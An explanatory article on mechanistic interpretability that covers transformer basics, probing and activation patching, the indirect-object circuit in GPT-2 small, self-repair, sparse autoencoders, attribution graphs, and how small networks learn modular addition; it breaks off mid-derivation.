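# What interpretability reveals about how AI models work, and why the mechanisms can defy expectation

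## What is unknown about a network whose every number can be read?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In one part of the field, mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers inside a trained network, change some of them, and try to work out how the network turns an input into an output. People wrote the programs that produced these networks and can read every number in them, but they still have to investigate what the networks learned. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, developers specify how a model learns and not what it learns.

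### What the numbers are

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and puts out one:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $w$'s are weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

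Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to pick good values in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that training instead starts from random values. The network processes a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and then a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the researchers' role to growing a tomato, because a person can water the plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

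Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model has a learned list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and this list is the starting state of the residual stream: a running list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its output. If $h_0$ is the starting list, then after $\ell$ layers (and leaving aside a rescaling step) the stream holds

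$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_j + \mathrm{MLP}_j\right)$$

The two terms in the sum are the two parts of a layer. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Attention carries information from one token to another, and it does so through several "heads" that run in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from every token's stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. When the head updates token $t$, the share that comes from token $s$, at or before $t$ in the text, is

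$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The head mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream of token $t$. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". Its starting list may include features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and the animal features may drop away in the attention layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, a final matrix and a normalising step turn the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

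### Why full access is not an explanation

Someone who has a model's weights can print every parameter, run any prompt and log every activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each of its neurons. (Outsiders often lack this access because the companies behind many leading systems keep the weights to themselves, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.) Yet this information is of little use for predicting what the model will do with a new prompt. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described the same problem in image recognition in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines perfectly well. But after training, nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog,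 except by pointing to millions of weights.

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem earlier. In the 1950s and 1960s, recordings from single cells went so well that explaining the brain cell by cell looked feasible. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalled sharing that excitement and then losing it. He imagined that someone had found the apocryphal grandmother cell, which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would establish that the cell exists, but not why it is there or how the outputs of earlier cells combine to produce it, and nobody could program a computer from it. Later in the book, he argued that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because it takes aerodynamics to make sense of a feather.

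Marr's remedy was to separate three levels of explanation, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure the system uses to reach that solution or come close to it. The implementation level covers the physical parts that run the procedure, or the weights and units in a network. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It adds, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the bill. Knowing that it adds doesn't tell us whether it uses decimal digits with carries or binary, and either procedure could run on cogwheels or a chip.

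The unknown part of a language model is the procedure that its trained weights make the matrix multiplications carry out. The hardware consists of logic gates with simple rules, the program is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the developers wrote the training objective themselves. Keller and Eisenmann list these known parts and still conclude that the model is a black box. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain why. They argue that without some interpretation of the trained network, one can only call its lists of numbers the "representations" and the whole run from input to output the "algorithm". That answer is correct but close to useless, because the same matrix multiplications run when a model adds two numbers, when it translates a poem, and even when its weights are random and its output is gibberish. A trained network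 is usually compared to a compiled computer program, in which one can read every byte but not the programmer's source code, although a neural network never had any source code.

The computational level is useful on its own. A model that learns to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant, and McCoy and colleagues tested this on several models. Ku and colleagues cite the results for GPT-4, a model from 2023, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29. We can predict this gap from the training objective without knowing how the model counts. The levels are also less separate in a network than in a cash register. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so some explanations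 may have to cover both.

Researchers describe the missing procedure in terms of features, circuits and mechanisms. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Barez and colleagues make the term testable by setting two requirements. A feature must be a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that predicts when a concept is present, and strengthening or suppressing it must change the related behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. On a diagram, the nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and the arrows show information passing between them. A mechanism is what the circuit describes in the network, meaning the parts, operations and organisation that together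 produce a given behaviour, and the description can be incomplete. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may represent refusal in other ways as well.

### What people expected to find inside

People commonly expect a network to contain little except remembered text. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) re-analyses data from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Some 45 per cent thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21 per cent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. A subtler, scholarly version of this view starts from the training objective. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie, who wrote in 2023 that language models "stitch together vectorized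 symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". They object that a simple objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution, for example, selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals hold territories and form social bonds. This objection seems to defeat the inference from the objective, but whether a given answer comes from memory or from something more general depends on the mechanism that produced it.

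*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects reasons to distrust the assumption, held by other people, that a network contains something like human reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues call the assumption tempting because the output so closely resembles human writing. But a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, predicts the next token better than people do. Image models rely more on texture than people do, so they recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. These findings don't rule out human-like steps in a particular case. Sharkey and colleagues add in a footnote that the assumption would not help much even if it were true, because the mechanism by which people write is also unknown.

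Another view is that no one can understand what happens inside a neural network. A *Guardian* editorial of New Year's Day 2019, which *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes at length, contrasted neural networks with airliners. Investigators can in theory reconstruct each small step that led to a crash, whereas neural networks "can't even in principle be debugged that way". Lillicrap and Kording argued for something close to this. Understanding, as far as anyone knows, needs a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways, but no one has managed to compress Go like that. General knowledge is even harder to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, a famous song has red ones, and no formula generates these facts. A network with broad abilities has to contain a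 great many of them, so it should be hard to compress into anything a person could follow. Lillicrap and Kording did not claim to have proved this, and allowed that understanding such a network might turn out to be possible.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, replies that a satisfying description is not guaranteed, but there should at least be one shorter than the full list of weights and activations. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against a compact account of a whole network. A model could hold an incompressible set of facts about balloons and still have a short, general procedure for retrieving them, or for adding two numbers.

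Researchers had been finding parts of networks they could interpret for decades. The history given by Barez and colleagues starts in 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode a concept. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. After deep learning took off, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualised what the layers of an image network had learned, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) and Li and colleagues (2016) inspected individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained them to. Between 2016 and 2019 many groups trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical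 and other properties from a network's activations. In 2020, work on image networks in the online journal *Distill* led to the "Circuits" programme, in which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Most of what is now called mechanistic interpretability grew out of that proposal.

### Four ways to be counterintuitive

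People often call the field's findings since then surprising, by which they can mean at least four different things. The algorithm a model uses may not be the one people use, its units may not match human concepts, it may contradict the model's own account of what it did, or it may be more orderly than expected.

A network may use an algorithm that is unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which work with waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Models also sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, with no apparent reason for the difference. Quanta Magazine compares this to checking the weather before brushing one's teeth,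 in order to use a hot pink toothbrush whenever it rains.

Researchers can also recognize a network's overall procedure without recognizing its parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, possibly because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a network uses coherent, reusable concepts for which people have no word. Researchers have mostly studied concepts they can name, so no one knows how common unnamed ones are.

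Showing that a model's account of how it reached an answer conflicts with the actual mechanism requires evidence of both. A chatbot will explain its answer on request, but the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Behaviour alone can only hint at a conflict. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. But when they had it sort words between "Julia" and "Ben", it often put home, parent and wedding with Julia and office, management and salary with Ben. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden associations, which is plausible, but the experiment compares two kinds of output and does not examine the mechanism.

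Models can be more orderly than people expect, but order in one place does not guarantee order in another. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3, which had learned from text, rated how similar pairs of musical tones are. Its ratings fell as the interval grew and rose again at the octave, so the tones fit best on a helix, as they do when human listeners rate them. The wave-based addition described under unfamiliar algorithms is also orderly. Hardly anyone would add that way by hand, but the method is a compact piece of mathematics. Quanta Magazine, however, reports models with many separate clusters of components that all do exactly the same thing, and models in which other parts change their behaviour and take over when researchers switch one part off.

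## How do researchers find a mechanism and check that it is real?

The search for a mechanism often starts with a probe, or simple classifier. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They record the activations $z$ at one layer for a few thousand sentences, label each sentence, and fit a matrix $W$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz)$$

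matches the labels, where softmax is the normalising step that turns scores into probabilities. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about number. It doesn't follow that the model uses this information, since there may be no later layer that reads the direction the probe found. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of current methods, describe probing as a way to rank the places worth examining, which researchers usually pair with a causal test.

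The logit lens, which dates from 2020 and is still in use, reads activations without changing them, as a probe does, but needs no training. It takes the model's final matrix, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. (The later discussion of self-report covers a newer method, the Jacobian lens.)

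A causal test changes a component and reruns the model. If $F$ is some output of interest, $o$ is the component's normal activation and $\tilde{o}$ is a replacement, then the effect is

$$\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where "do" means that the experimenter forces the value and lets everything downstream recompute. In an ablation, the replacement removes what the component had to contribute on this input. The crudest choice is zero, but later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant, so researchers often substitute that average (mean ablation) or the component's output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second run on a prompt that differs from the first in some chosen respect.

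### Patching one name

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the paper scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. Both measures ignore every other word the model might produce. The right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, puts the model's accuracy at about 80 per cent.

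To patch, we need a second prompt. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Call the original prompt clean and this one corrupted. The experimenter runs both and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head at the last word with the value that the head had in the clean run. The layers after it compute as usual. With $LD$ for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the restored fraction is

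$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here is a case with invented numbers. The clean run gives 3, the corrupted run gives −3 and the patched run gives 1.5, so

$$R = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

The output of this one head moved the model three quarters of the way from "John" back to "Mary". A head with no influence would score 0, and one that restored the clean answer completely would score 1. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, because two heads on the same route may pass along the same information. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. These two differ only in who gives the drink, so a head that responds to the grammar of "gave a drink to" has much the same output in both runs. Patching it will give a score near 0, even if the model could not answer correctly without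 it.

Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction. They ran the normal sentence, replaced activations with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for heads whose replacement lowered the score. They also devised a finer version, path patching, which sends the replacement along only some routes, such as from a head to the output without passing through any other head. This separates heads that affect the output directly from those that act through other heads. Patching every component of a large model takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a quick screening with gradients, followed by patching the best candidates. The gradients estimate how much a slight change in a component's activation would change the output.

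### The circuit and its oddities

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads by working backwards from the output. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use this information to change the queries of the "name mover heads", so that these attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding names through the name movers' weights. The name was among the top five output tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

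The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of "John" in the sentence, like a pointer in programming, and the name itself matters less. The circuit also includes induction heads, which researchers already knew for their role in continuing repeated phrases. Here their output serves as another marker of John's position, so researchers can't safely infer what a head does in a given task from its usual function.

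Two heads worked against the right answer. They resemble name movers, except that they lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and the logit difference rose when Wang and colleagues patched them. They guessed that such heads help the model hedge and avoid high loss when it is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested what triggers these heads by replacing the input they receive from the name movers. The heads then attended about equally to both names instead of favouring "Mary". So they respond to a name that earlier heads have promoted, and lower its score.

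Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name movers at once, to check for copies they had missed. Even more surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, when the circuit should have failed. Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, but one had mainly copied the wrong name.

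Such redundancy makes a circuit hard to verify. An obvious test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the rest can still do the task. The 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Yet a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the opposing heads came even closer to the full model, so this test can't show whether a circuit is complete. If a model has two separate routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them would pass. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. Performance was similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They acknowledge that their account is therefore incomplete.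 It also leaves open what the MLP blocks contribute, although the model needs them. The model could still do the task without any single block except the first, but not when they removed every block after the first.

The researchers had more success testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent, whereas an extra sentence about John did not raise the error rate. This seems to me better evidence than the 87 per cent, because the test used sentences unlike those that led to the circuit. However, someone could have thought of this test without knowing about any of the heads.

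### Why removing a part understates its role

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They took 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit when it goes straight to the final matrix. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and everything after it recomputes.

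For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of something they may need. When an earlier attention layer was removed, a later one increased its contribution, which is why the effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the leading answer, much like the opposing heads in GPT-2 small, and they lowered it less once the layer that promoted the answer was missing. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so the drop measured by ablation would be only about 30 per cent of such a layer's direct contribution.

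Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small numerical example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but after its removal the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, and found it in several families of models. It was very noisy. The model might compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. Some of the self-repair comes from rescaling, not from other components taking over the head's function. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including the other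 contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling.

Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers write to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one wrote. The pattern emerges during training. It is absent from GPT-2, which does have backup heads, so it can't fully explain self-repair.

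A small drop after an ablation is thus weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Researchers can also measure the component's direct effect, remove likely substitutes along with it, and check which later parts changed. Ablation still provides some signal because other parts usually compensate only partially.

### Splitting activations into features

Heads and layers are large units, and the same head may do unrelated things in different texts. Single neurons are often no better. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes how active each feature is on a list of activations $x$:

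$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

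The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations from thousands of features at once, and none of them would have to be meaningful. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every direction to match.

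Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which features to find, so they have to work out what each one represents. They guess from the texts on which a feature is most active, then check that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the output accordingly. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. But 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

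### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder lists the features at one point in the network but doesn't show the computation between points. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that this computation is difficult to trace through the MLP blocks because each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead used transcoders, which have the same sparse design but take the input of an MLP block and learn to predict its output, so a transcoder can stand in for the block. Patrawala and colleagues add another reason to prefer transcoders, particularly those that span several layers. An autoencoder will catalogue features even if the next layer is about to cancel them.

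Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

Replacing all the MLP blocks with these estimates gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

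That is far too low for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real and the estimated MLP outputs as "error" terms, and they freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The local model now reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, by construction. Freezing also means that each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

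$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the routes between them that pass through no other feature. With invented numbers, a source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input.

These contributions are the arrows of an attribution graph, and the nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

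Ameisen and colleagues prompted the 18-layer model with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a made-up organisation, and it correctly continued with "DAG". The graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to features that promote the right initial in the right place, and these led to features for saying "DAG". The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the local model might reach the same output by a different route. To test it, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features in the original model. Reversing the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

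More broadly, they compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they disturbed the original and the local model in the same way, the two reacted similarly one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore good for suggesting what to test, but the arrows in them still need testing before they count as findings.

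Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved there. In the circuit for "John" and "Mary", the S-inhibition heads perform the decisive step by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of that sentence would omit this step, which researchers found by path patching through the name movers' queries.

In 2026 researchers use both old and new methods. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers probes, ablation and patching, as well as circuits built from transcoder features. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing power to train, but public software has made the approach easier to adopt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used an open library called circuit-tracer, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied simpler, single-layer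 transcoders to a model that takes in images as well as text, and human experts worked out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the method to image generators, which start from noise and remove it in steps. One of its graphs traces what activates a feature for cat eyes at a single position and a single step, and explaining the whole picture would take many more graphs.

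## How do neural networks add numbers?

Addition suits interpretability research because nobody disputes the right answer and there are several well-understood ways to reach it. Much of the work has used modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a number $p$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a + b$ modulo 113, then worked out its method from the weights. The model has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its input consists of the tokens $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

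### Addition as rotation

The model places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating. The embedding, the learned list of numbers for each token, contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Increasing $a$ by 1 moves the point $k/p$ of a full turn. After $p$ such increases, the point is back at the start, so the model needs no separate step to wrap around.

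Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, for which there are textbook identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These require multiplication, but a layer of weights can only scale its inputs and add them. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to attention, where each head multiplies a token's value by the share of attention it gives that token. In two of the four heads, the share given to $a$ and the value it multiplies are waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly enlarge the embeddings. The neurons then do the rest of the multiplication.

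Finally, the model gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos(wc) + \sin w(a+b)\sin(wc)$$

For a given candidate $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the last matrix can store them as weights, and this step needs no further multiplication of inputs. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $k = 1$, so that each number is a seventh of a turn from the next. The point for 3 is $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$ and the point for 5 is $(-0.22,\ -0.97)$. The identities give

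$$\cos w(a+b) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = (0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78$$

which are the coordinates of the point for 1. That is correct, since 3 + 5 = 8, which is one more than 7. The candidates score as follows:

| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With $p = 113$ the points are much closer together. At $k = 1$, the neighbours of the right answer score $\cos(2\pi/113) = 0.998$, so a little noise could put one of them ahead. Changing the frequency only shifts the near-ties to other candidates. At $k = 14$ the neighbours drop to 0.71, but the candidates 8 away score 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of a full cycle.

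The model therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k = 35$, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores −0.990, which almost cancels its score at $k = 14$. Only the right answer is at the peak of all five waves, so if we give the frequencies equal weight, it totals 5, while a candidate 8 away totals about 1.4 and a neighbour about −2.

### How strong is the evidence?

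Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found the waves at every stage of the model. Only six frequencies were appreciably large in the embeddings, and later parts of the model made significant use of five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, formulas with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activation. The map from neurons to outputs consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across all pairs of inputs and all candidate answers.

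A pattern this regular is unlikely to be an accident, but ablation better tests whether the model depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. The loss was already tiny, so this improvement has no practical value, but it suggests that the parts of the logits this explanation leaves out are mostly noise.

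The particular frequencies seem to depend on chance. Four more models with the same design but different random starting weights used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

### Where the sudden jump comes from

Nanda and colleagues trained their model on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to discover the rule suddenly.

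Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the model. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised the training pairs, and its answers didn't depend on the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies reduced performance on the training pairs more and more, although performance on unseen pairs barely changed. The model was building the general method long before it got better at unseen pairs.

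The jump came in a third phase, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the model lost what it had memorised. The cause appears to be weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. The rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it works, weight decay favours it. The models did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

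*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, another paper from 2023, also describes modular addition in terms of a memorising and a generalising circuit, and hypothesises that only these two kinds matter for the loss. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simpler network without attention and divide the process slightly differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the waves.

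These accounts explain a sudden change in behaviour by a gradual change in the mechanism, which is reassuring for anyone who hopes to foresee new abilities. But Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished model before looking back over its training, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the sudden change will happen.

### The clock and the pizza

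Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation method the "clock" and tested whether a network would learn it under other conditions. They used $p = 59$ and fixed the attention layer to give every token the same weight, so it could no longer multiply one wave by another and could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned to answer every pair correctly.

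According to Zhong and colleagues, it did so by averaging the two points on the circle. In the example with $p = 7$, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is $(-0.56,\ -0.27)$, which lies inside the circle, 0.62 from the centre. The other pairs that add up to 1, such as 4 and 4, 0 and 1, or 2 and 6, have different midpoints, but all lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

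Neurons can do this without multiplying. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The line for an answer runs at half that answer's angle, so the network also has to double an angle, for which there is a convenient approximation:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The resulting score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

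$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

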